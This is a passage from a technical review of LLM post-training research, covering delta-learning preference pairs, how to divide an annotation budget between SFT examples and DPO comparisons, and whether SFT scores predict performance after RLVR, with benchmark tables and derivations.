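| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | | | 63.0 |

Tülu 3's own pairs came from much larger models, and having GPT-4o judge them cost about $10,000.

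The best result does not clearly show a model learning from a weaker one, because Qwen 3B matches Tülu on average and is far ahead on MATH (63.1 against 31.2). Tülu gained an average of 8.1 points on the seven tests where Qwen 3B was ahead and 2.6 on the four where Qwen 3B was behind. About a third of the total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where Tülu rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

The 1.5B model is a better test because it beats Tülu only on MATH. Tülu still gained more than a point on average across the other ten benchmarks. The hypothesis therefore holds, but much of the rise from 57.2 to 63.4 could come from ordinary learning from a model with different strengths. Longer answers are an unlikely explanation, since the 3B model's chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones and the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

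### Which differences help?

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's results improved as the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers grew, but levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points. Better chosen answers also helped, but only until the model that wrote them was about as strong as Tülu.

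By contrast, SFT on the chosen answers helped only when the model that wrote them was stronger than Tülu. Even SFT on the 72B model's answers helped less than DPO with the 3B model's answers as the chosen ones. Tülu had already trained on answers from strong models, so it had less to gain from further imitation. The same would be true of a model fine-tuned on a good curated set.

Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and a 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was teaching Tülu to avoid answers better than its own.

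The main result survived several changes to the method:

- GPT-4o agreed with the rule that the larger model's answer is better on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9 instead of 63.4.
- The same recipe raised another SFT model, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, while its developers' own pairs gave 54.8.
- SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, reached 62.4.

### Why a difference can point the right way

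Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. The model uses a list of weights $\theta$ to answer yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the ideal weights $\theta^*$. A student model learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a weaker one, $\theta_r$.

When the teachers agree, the update is zero. When they disagree, the stronger teacher is right more often. For example, if the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time and disagree on 400 of 1,000 questions, the stronger one is right on 250 of those and the weaker one on 150. The average update points along the difference between the teachers' directions:

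$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. A small step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 n$$

where $n$ measures how far the errors in $v$ overlap with the student's own. With many weights, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $n$ is close to zero and most pairs of unequal teachers help. Both teachers can be worse than the student.

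Besides the variance of rewards, the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ is another reason to expect a better SFT model to gain less. It is 0.35 for a student that is 80% accurate and 0.10 for one that is 90% accurate. For teachers like the two above, the formula guarantees that at least 90% of teacher pairs help the first student once it has about 1,600 weights, while the same guarantee for the second student requires about 29,000.

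The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If all three models make unrelated errors, the same geometry shows that the student improves from 80% to only 80.2% at the best stopping point, and falls to 57% with endless training. If the two teachers err in the same direction and differ only in how far, subtraction cancels most of the error and the student can reach 87%. This may be a reason to pair models from the same family. The decline with endless training also fits the finding in *Olmo 3* that more preference data eventually hurts. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

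### When imitation made Olmo 3 worse

The Allen Institute applied delta learning to the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. *Olmo 3* compares DPO on these pairs with further SFT on the chosen answers alone, both starting from a development checkpoint.

| Model | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
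| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after more SFT on chosen answers | 64.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of them, including AIME 2025 (from 58.8 to 66.3), and lowered three, including IFEval (from 79.7 to 75.2).

The Olmo team suspects that the chosen answers were weaker than those the model had already seen in SFT. But Qwen3 32B outscored the student by 13 points, so this is not a case of a weak model improving a stronger one. Less thorough checking may be part of the reason the chosen answers were weaker. The team had tested many of the original SFT answers for correctness, but filtered the chosen answers only by topic and for mentions of other models' identities. A fairer test of imitation would use only chosen answers that passed the same checks as the SFT answers.

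DPO did more than make the model's usual correct answers more frequent. On AIME, it also raised Pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct) for $k$ up to 32, even though the model's answers had become less varied.

DPO also left the model better prepared for RLVR. The following scores are on the same ten tests after 1,000 steps of RLVR.

| Starting point | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Gain |
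|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

The better starting point gained slightly less but still finished ahead, with its lead falling from 2.6 points to 2.2. These are single runs, so the 0.4-point difference in gains could be noise. About a third of the final lead comes from GPQA, a test of science questions.

Olmo 3's preference pairs did not work as well for every model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes how DPO on these pairs at first left Instella less accurate than SFT had. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, and its developers had to switch off the mechanism that balances the load between those parts. The same recipe did not reduce accuracy in a model without experts.

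### The case for better chosen answers

Pan and colleagues also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but their conclusion seems to contradict delta learning. They used a reward model to rank five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. Before DPO, Tülu's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
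| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the best chosen answers with low-ranked ones lowered performance by 10.7 points, while replacing the worst rejected answers with high-ranked ones lowered it by only 2.9. Changing the chosen answer also changes the gap in quality between it and the rejected answer, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate these effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed about the same, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 points from widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers.

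They then compared SFT on the best answers with a form of DPO that used the same answers as the chosen ones and took the rejected ones from the model during training. The win rates were 35.8% for SFT and 37.6% for DPO, and the other four tests differed by less than a point. In this setting, SFT on good examples could teach most of what the preference pairs taught.

However, the same experiments show a benefit from contrasting the best answers with the worst. DPO on the fixed best-over-worst pairs had almost the same AlpacaEval win rate as SFT on the best answers, but did better on other evaluations.

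| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| SFT on the best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 |

Much of that advantage disappeared when the rejected answers were nearly as good as the chosen ones. The rejected answers therefore mattered more than the AlpacaEval scores alone suggest.

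### How both findings can be true

Most of the disagreement comes down to who writes the rejected answers. Because every pair starts with a weight of one half, the average update early in DPO is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_l}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\Big)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are again the distributions of chosen and rejected answers, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in parameters that would make an answer more likely. The first average is SFT on the chosen answers. The second average is SFT on the rejected answers, and DPO subtracts it.

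If the model in training writes the rejected answers, the second average is zero. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing down each answer as often as the model already gives it has no net effect. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small values of $\beta$, this leaves only SFT on the chosen answers and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a weaker model writes the rejected answers, the second average is not zero. Faults common to the chosen and rejected answers then tend to cancel, and the update favours whatever the chosen answers do differently.

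Pan and colleagues' formula for the end of training, given earlier, leads to the same result. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a student gives answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2 at probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The chosen answers are worse than the student's own, and a still weaker model gives the three answers at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Training | Probabilities of rewards 0, 1 and 2 | Average reward |
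|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 1.20 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.80 |
| DPO, rejecting the student's own answers | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.80 |
| DPO, rejecting the weaker model's answers | 0.09, 0.36, 0.55 | 1.45 |

In the last row, the best answer makes up only a fifth of the chosen answers, but it becomes more likely because it is even rarer among the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues' formula allows answers much better than the chosen ones after DPO whenever the rejected answers are bad in an informative way, although they call it unreasonable to expect such answers.

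The choice of test explains some of the remaining disagreement. When the Olmo team updated an older recipe for preference data with better models and a better judge, the average score did not improve (55.4 against 55.5), apparently because all the answers were now good. Adding answers from weak models and always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer raised the average to 57.4. Scores on reasoning and code rose, but AlpacaEval hardly changed (47.5 to 47.0). Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers had its largest effect on AlpacaEval.

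Adding the judged pairs to the delta-learning pairs raised Olmo's average from 57.6 to 60.4. More than two-thirds of that gain came from the reasoning test BBH, so the improvement is less general than the average suggests.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for better rejected answers because, when the quality gap is large, the two answers are easy to tell apart and the pair soon stops affecting training, though all pairs start with the same weight. A very small gap can also leave little to learn. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained on 2,000 pairs whose answers had tied scores. Using good answers instead of bad ones changed the length-controlled win rate by less than a point, but all the win rates were below 5%, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

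A curated SFT set can teach a model much of what it would learn from the chosen answers in DPO. A well-chosen set of rejected answers may still help after SFT has stopped helping, because it can show the model mistakes that the SFT set doesn't contain.

### When a pair teaches the wrong difference

DPO can exploit differences in style, such as the bold text mentioned earlier. Suppose a larger model uses it in 80% of its answers and a smaller one in 30%. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows that if a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, looking at that feature alone identifies the chosen answer with probability

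$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}|p_c-p_r|$$

which is 75% here. More data from the same two models does not weaken this shortcut.

In that paper, DPO on pairs from many models, ranked by a judge, raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2's average by 4.8 points. Sets written by a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. One of those sets used Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the models behind Olmo 3's pairs, though without their written reasoning. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, did better than using a single pair of models for three of the four other models tested. These results mean that a larger model's answer is not automatically a useful chosen answer, although Geng and colleagues did gain 5 points on the larger OLMo 2 7B with a single pair of models.

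Training on preference pairs can also make a model less safe. The pairs that gave Tülu its best average lowered its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the preferred responses came from the model that was worse on this measure. This can't fully explain the drop, because resistance also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pairs, where the larger model is harder to jailbreak. Tülu 3's own pairs lowered it to 79.1, and the prompts that all these sets share may be partly responsible.

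It is also unclear how much the pairs teach about correctness. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers to 3,500 mathematics problems, testing all four combinations of right and wrong for the chosen and rejected answers. Every combination raised the model's score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Even preferring wrong answers to right ones helped, so at least part of the gain must have come from something other than learning which final answers were correct.

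Pairs from a larger and a smaller model in the same family can also fail to help. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used pairs from 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models trained to search for information, and the stronger student's score on multi-step questions fell by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that the two models had adapted to tasks of different difficulty, so the larger one was not simply a better version of the smaller.

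## How should a fixed annotation budget be divided between examples and comparisons?

A budget of fewer than about 1,000 items is best spent entirely on SFT examples. A larger budget is usually best spent mostly on preference pairs, with the rest on SFT examples, although a fairly wide range of splits works almost as well. The main evidence is *Balancing the Budget* by Raghavendra and colleagues, which covers more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs. It supports a small SFT stage but doesn't test one built from curated examples.

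### Four tasks, five splits

Raghavendra and colleagues considered a developer who has prompts for one task but no answers or labels. The budget ranged from 100 to 20,000 items, each either one SFT example or one preference pair. They gave 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the items to SFT and the rest to DPO. They mainly trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and checked the results on smaller models from both families.

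The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. GPT-4o compared the summaries and helpful answers with reference answers, while IFEval measured instruction following and GSM8K measured mathematics.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone did best with budgets under about 1,000 items. As budgets grew, the better splits had a larger share of preference pairs, often three for every SFT example. On every task except instruction-following, 5,000 items with 25% SFT examples did as well as 20,000 items with 75%.

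That last result is odder than it first looks. The smaller budget buys 1,250 examples and 3,750 pairs, and the larger one buys 15,000 examples and 5,000 pairs. The larger set has more of both, so this isn't a case of pairs beating examples at the same price. Almost 14,000 further examples and 1,250 further pairs simply made no difference to the final score. The extra examples may have been redundant, or they may have left a model that benefited less from DPO. (Redundancy is likely in mathematics, because GSM8K has only about 7,500 training questions, and 15,000 examples would have to include several answers to many of them.)

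In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. Very small sets of preference pairs can also give no benefit. When Feng and Yang made 325 pairs from 65 sonnet prompts, DPO never improved on the SFT model.

### Why a few examples matter so much

Raghavendra and colleagues divided a fixed budget of 10,000 items between SFT examples and preference comparisons, using 1,000, 100 or no SFT examples. DPO without any SFT worked badly in mathematics, but giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT first raised scores on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. Instruction-following improved more gradually as the number of SFT examples rose.

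The researchers think a few examples help by teaching the reference model the required format. The training answers give numbered steps, then the result on its own line. The base model often replied with a bare number, even when its instructions described the format. DPO penalises movement away from the reference model, so it is poorly suited to teaching a format that model hardly ever uses. After a little SFT, the format is already likely, and DPO can improve the content.

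Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers from each model to check this. The base model trained only with DPO produced some step-by-step reasoning but rarely the exact format, and its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data. When training on 1,000 examples came before DPO, the average was 446. On one problem about the price of a pair of boots, the base model gave a wrong answer of $200, and the DPO-only model kept repeating the same line. The model trained only on the 1,000 examples laid out its steps correctly but subtracted $5 where it should have added it. Only the model trained with both stages got the right answer, $104.

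Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, slightly improved the mathematics scores of DPO on the base model. This fits the explanation too.

The design of the mathematics pairs probably exaggerates the effect. A Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint already trained on 1,000 SFT examples wrote the answers, so they resembled the output of a model with a small SFT stage much more than that of a base model. GPT-4o's marking scheme also gave a wrong answer 3 out of 5 if it was in the perfect format and 2 if it was in another format, so some pairs would have rewarded format alone. A base model trained on pairs of its own answers might have had less trouble, although few of those answers would have been good.

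### What $10 buys

Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics example and $0.0011 for each comparison, using GPT-4o at February 2025 prices. The table shows what $10 would buy.

| Money spent on examples | Examples | Comparisons | Examples as a share of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,347 | 0 | 100% |
| 75% | 3,260 | 2,272 | 59% |
| 50% | 2,173 | 4,545 | 32% |
| 25% | 1,086 | 6,818 | 14% |
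| 0% | 0 | 9,090 | 0% |

Every row has well over 1,000 items, so the study's results favour buying both examples and comparisons. The mix that often did best, one example to three comparisons, would be 1,785 examples and 5,357 comparisons. Examples would then make up a quarter of the items but take 41% of the money.

A $10 budget does not fully cover the bottom row, because making the comparisons required a checkpoint trained on 1,000 examples, which cost $2.30. The remaining $7.70 pays for 7,000 comparisons. A developer who already owns the 1,000 examples would train on them, so 1,000 examples and 7,000 comparisons is a sensible split for $10, though the study did not test that exact mix.

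Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other prices, with an example costing from ten times as much as a comparison to a fifth as much. Beyond some initial SFT, more examples were worth buying only when the budget was small or examples were much cheaper than comparisons.

They leave out the cost of training because they consider it tiny, which is true relative to the cost of human annotation but not of data this cheap. They report about an hour of GPU time for 10,000 examples at $1.75 an hour, which works out to $0.000175 per example, not the $0.00001 they print. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, a follow-up study by Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), gives a cost of about $0.0003 per pair for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the 25% row would then add roughly $2 to the $10.

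### If people do the annotation

Raghavendra and colleagues cite human annotation prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per example and $0.67 per comparison. At those prices, $10 buys 10 to 20 examples or 14 comparisons, which is far too few to divide usefully.

| Purchase | Synthetic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples | $2.30 | $500–1,000 |
| 1,250 examples and 3,750 comparisons | $7 | $3,100–3,800 |
| 15,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons | $40 | $10,900–18,400 |

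Human annotation thus raises the point at which comparisons become worthwhile from a couple of dollars to about $500 to $1,000. It also makes a poor split more expensive. The sets in the last two rows performed equally well on three tasks, so choosing the larger one wastes $33 on synthetic data or at least $7,000 on human work.

The relative price of examples and comparisons is much less certain. Raghavendra and colleagues say that a human example costs one to two times as much as a comparison, but their own figures give 0.75 to 1.5 times. Other estimates of the price of a comparison vary more widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on reward models, gives $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, while *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) assumes $1.30. Depending on which figures are right, an example could cost ten times as much as a comparison or less than half as much.

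Carefully written examples must cost more than $1. At the prices above, an annotator paid $15 an hour would have two to four minutes for each answer, too little to write several good paragraphs. Because judging answers is easier than writing them, paying for high-quality human examples should shift the best split further towards comparisons.

Lambert advises collecting comparisons on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, whereas examples have no such restriction. A developer would therefore buy examples first, run SFT, then buy comparisons of the resulting model's answers. Improving the examples afterwards could make the comparisons a worse match for the retrained model. Real contracts are also much larger than these budgets. Lambert estimates that a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, with deliveries over roughly six weeks and a good part of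 the early batches unusable.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether human preference data are worth the price by spending equal amounts on human and synthetic data. The synthetic pairs cost one or two cents each. On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. On summarisation, human data never caught up. A small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen 2.5 7B's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and the model needed about 6,000 to recover.

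In that study, the chosen answer in each pair became an SFT example before DPO used the whole pair, so the budget did not have to be divided. The quality of a chosen answer is limited, however, by the model that wrote it. Raghavendra and colleagues used separate prompts for the two stages because reusing prompts had given worse results in early trials. Neither paper reports a proper comparison of the two approaches.

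### How exact does the split need to be?

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same four tasks with models of up to 14 billion parameters. They looked for the whole set of splits that come close to the best one. If $r$ is the share of the budget spent on SFT and $P(r)$ is the final score, the near-optimal region for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{r : P(r) \geq (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r')\}$$

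With a tolerance of 10%, if the best split scores 60, any split that scores at least 54 is acceptable. For models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and budgets of 5,000 items or more, the acceptable splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. Scores differed less between splits as budgets grew.

The choice still matters, because six points in 60 is several times the lead that the curated TuluTalk mixture had over its rivals. Some regions are also wide because training barely changed the score. Qwen 2.5 7B scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and about 2.3 after it, so even a split that produced no improvement would have come close to the best.

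With a stricter tolerance of 5%, dividing the budget in half landed in the near-optimal region only 20% of the time for Llama on helpfulness, 40% for Llama on instruction-following and 60% for Qwen on instruction-following. Wang and colleagues recommend trying the five splits on the smallest model in the family and using the middle of that model's near-optimal region. This worked at least 90% of the time in the same three settings. Trying five splits of 10,000 items costs about $2 in computing on a 1-billion-parameter model. On an 8-billion-parameter model it costs about $10, as much as the whole synthetic budget above.

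Studies of reinforcement learning show a similar pattern, though they use no preference pairs. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples of protein function prediction between SFT and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0.77 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. A 20% SFT share scored 0.95, and a 40% share scored 0.92. The paper tested no share between zero and 20%, so the best share could be below 20%. *SPEAR* (2026) varied the SFT share in steps of 10% for a 4-billion-parameter model learning competition mathematics. Results were best at 30% and declined gradually beyond that.

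In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove a comparable result for statistical estimation. They show that some true labels are essential and that comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price.

### Does a small SFT stage have to be a curated one?

*Balancing the Budget* varies the amount of SFT data but not its quality. Its cold-start test uses 1,000 examples, the same number as LIMA, but they were not selected the way LIMA's were. Raghavendra and colleagues kept only mathematics answers with the correct result and, for helpfulness, used the highest-rated answer to each prompt. Their results therefore support a small first stage of lightly filtered examples, but leave open whether stricter filtering would improve it.

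Filtering also raises the price of each example. Suppose that rating an answer costs $0.0011, the same as a comparison, and that a developer keeps the best 18%, as AlpaGasus did. Each surviving example then costs about $0.019, or 17 times as much as a comparison, because the developer has also paid for the rejected ones. In the $10 budget, the $2.50 that bought 1,086 examples would buy only 132. Those 132 would have to teach the format as well as the full set did, and preferably teach something more. Surviving examples cost much less for someone filtering a public dataset, who pays only for the ratings.

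Better examples could move the best split in either direction. If fewer are needed to establish the format, more money is left for comparisons. But if the model also learns from them what it would have learned from comparisons, the comparisons are worth less.

Later work comes close to testing this division but does not test it directly. *Datasets and Recipes for Video Temporal Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to find the moment in a video that matches a description. A selected SFT set gave better results after reinforcement learning than a larger unfiltered one. However, the two sets differed in both size and quality, and the paper did not trade SFT data against data for the later stage. Djuhera and colleagues changed the SFT mixture but not the preference pairs, so they tested the effect of SFT data quality, not how to divide a budget. *Theoretical Perspectives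 on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) recommends small, high-quality SFT sets because, in its mathematical model, more SFT data strengthens skills that pretraining neglected but weakens others.

Meta changed both the quality of its examples and how it divided its budget between examples and comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023) reports a notable improvement when its developers replaced millions of public examples with several thousand better ones, before the move to comparisons described earlier. It does not report what the same money would have achieved with ordinary examples and the same comparisons. Testing this would require running each split with both filtered and unfiltered examples, and including the cost of discarded examples in the filtered version's budget.

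## Can a better fine-tuned model end up worse after further training?

A model that scores higher after SFT can end up worse after further training, though it usually stays ahead. The strongest evidence comes from RLVR on mathematics, where a program checks the model's answers. Only part of the evidence carries over to DPO, which trains on preference pairs instead.

### How RLVR differs from DPO

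Most of the RLVR studies use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and a program marks each one right or wrong. GRPO makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If every answer in the group is right, or every one is wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the chance of such a wasted group as

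$$(1-p)^g + p^g$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem and $g$ is the number of answers. With eight answers, the model wastes fewer than 1% of groups on a problem it solves half the time, but 85% on a problem it solves 2% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer wastes every group.

DPO on a fixed set of pairs doesn't have this problem. Every pair starts with the same weight, whatever the SFT model would have written, so even a model with very uniform answers can learn from other models' answers. The variety of the model's own answers matters again when developers sample both answers in each pair from the SFT model, or use RLHF with a reward model. The RLVR results are therefore a reasonable warning for those two methods and a weaker one for DPO on public pairs. The effects are unlikely to be the same size in any of the three, because preference labels also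 reward style, and a reward model can give different scores to two wrong answers that a checker would mark the same.

### When a higher SFT score misleads

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO. They averaged each model's scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one setting, with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the score after SFT explained 43% of the variation in the final score, a correlation of about 0.66. Models with higher SFT scores therefore tended to have higher final scores, but not reliably.

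Repeating the same data was one way to raise the first score without raising the last. Mistral NeMo 12B kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its score after GRPO stopped improving after two. In another comparison, Llama models trained on fewer, repeated examples started 5 points ahead on a set of 500 mathematics problems and finished 5.9 points behind models trained on more varied data. (Some of these runs also used a higher learning rate, so repetition may not be the only cause.)

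Choosing the shortest worked solutions had a similar effect. SFT scores rose faster than with randomly chosen solutions, but final scores were significantly lower. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions are easy to learn because they resemble what the model already writes, but prepare it less well for RLVR.

Neither practice is always harmful. With the same SFT compute, two epochs on half the data usually beat one epoch on all of it, both before and after GRPO. For Qwen3 4B, the best final score in the study came from SFT on the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest solutions together. Most of the other selections gave this model a lower final score than running GRPO directly on the base model, even though all of them had greatly improved its score after SFT. Short solutions may be harmful mainly when they replace long ones.

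### Held-out loss and Pass@64

Kang and colleagues then looked for measurements after SFT that would predict the final score better. One is the loss on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the SFT data but are not used in training. With enough epochs, this loss rises even while benchmark scores are still improving. Models with a higher held-out loss gained less from GRPO. This loss can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of data. For instance, a model trained on short solutions might have a high loss on long ones just because they are unfamiliar.

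Their other measure, Pass@64, avoids this problem. GRPO can turn an answer that the model finds occasionally into one it finds usually, but it has nothing to reinforce if the model never finds the answer. Pass@64 shows how many problems are within reach. To estimate it, they sampled $n = 256$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and applied the formula

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

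averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ answers that contain only wrong ones. An invented example with two problems and four answers to each shows what the measure adds.

| | Correct answers, problem 1 | Correct answers, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 83% |

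Model B has six possible pairs of answers for each problem, and only one pair contains two wrong answers, so its Pass@2 is 5/6. The two models have the same Pass@1, but GRPO could improve model B on both problems and model A on neither.

The next table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the final score. A value of 1 would mean the prediction put the SFT models in the right order.

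| What varied in SFT | Model | Score after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of dataset | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of dataset | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was most useful for choosing between datasets, the decision curation involves. Each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3, the model for which SFT scores had been least informative, out of these tests because its final scores were so close together.

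All four correlations in the "Score after SFT" column are clearly positive. Choosing the SFT model with the highest score would have been a decent rule in these experiments, though not the best one.

### PEAR: preparing a model to learn from its own answers

Changing the SFT loss can produce reversals even when the data stay the same. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on logic puzzles. It scored 10% after ordinary SFT and 37.5% after SFT with a loss that counts only tokens to which the model already gives a fairly high probability. After identical GRPO training, both versions scored 42.5%. Qwen3 1.7B scored slightly lower with a similar loss than with ordinary SFT before GRPO (20% against 22.5%) and much lower after it (10% against 30%).

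Zhang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two stages. In SFT, the model (the student) imitates solutions written by another model (the teacher), whereas in GRPO it learns from its own solutions. A step that leads the teacher to the right answer may not help a student that would never continue from it in the same way, so teaching the student to take that step can do harm.

Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to such steps. It multiplies the SFT loss on token $t$ of a solution by

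$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

where $T$ is the length of the solution and $\gamma$ is 0.999. The product compares how likely the student and the teacher are to write the rest of the solution. Suppose two tokens remain, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and the student 0.3 and 0.4. Ignoring $\gamma$, the weight is 0.12/0.72, so the current token counts for a sixth of its usual amount. In practice, Zhang and colleagues keep each token's ratio between about 0.92 and 1.35 to prevent extreme weights. One unlikely token therefore changes little, while a long stretch of disagreement changes the weight a great deal.

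| Model | Test | Ordinary SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Mathematics, average | 39% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | Mathematics, average | 35% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Mathematics, average | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Logic puzzles of a new kind | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Logic puzzles of a new kind | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | IFEval | 37.3% | 57.7% |

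The typical gain in mathematics is 4 to 6 points. The exception is a 25-point gain for a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. That model scored only 1% on AIME 2024 after ordinary SFT and GRPO, so PEAR's advantage may come largely from avoiding damage in this case. The IFEval result is the closest to ordinary assistant behaviour, but a program still checks the answers. Zhang and colleagues leave RLHF with a learned reward model to future work.

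PEAR can still produce the reversals it is meant to prevent. In the results for Qwen3 1.7B, one PEAR run had the highest score after SFT (32.5%) but fell to 22.5% after GRPO, below ordinary SFT. Another rose from 20% to 45%. Nearly all the puzzle scores in that comparison are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles and a standard error of around 5 points, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

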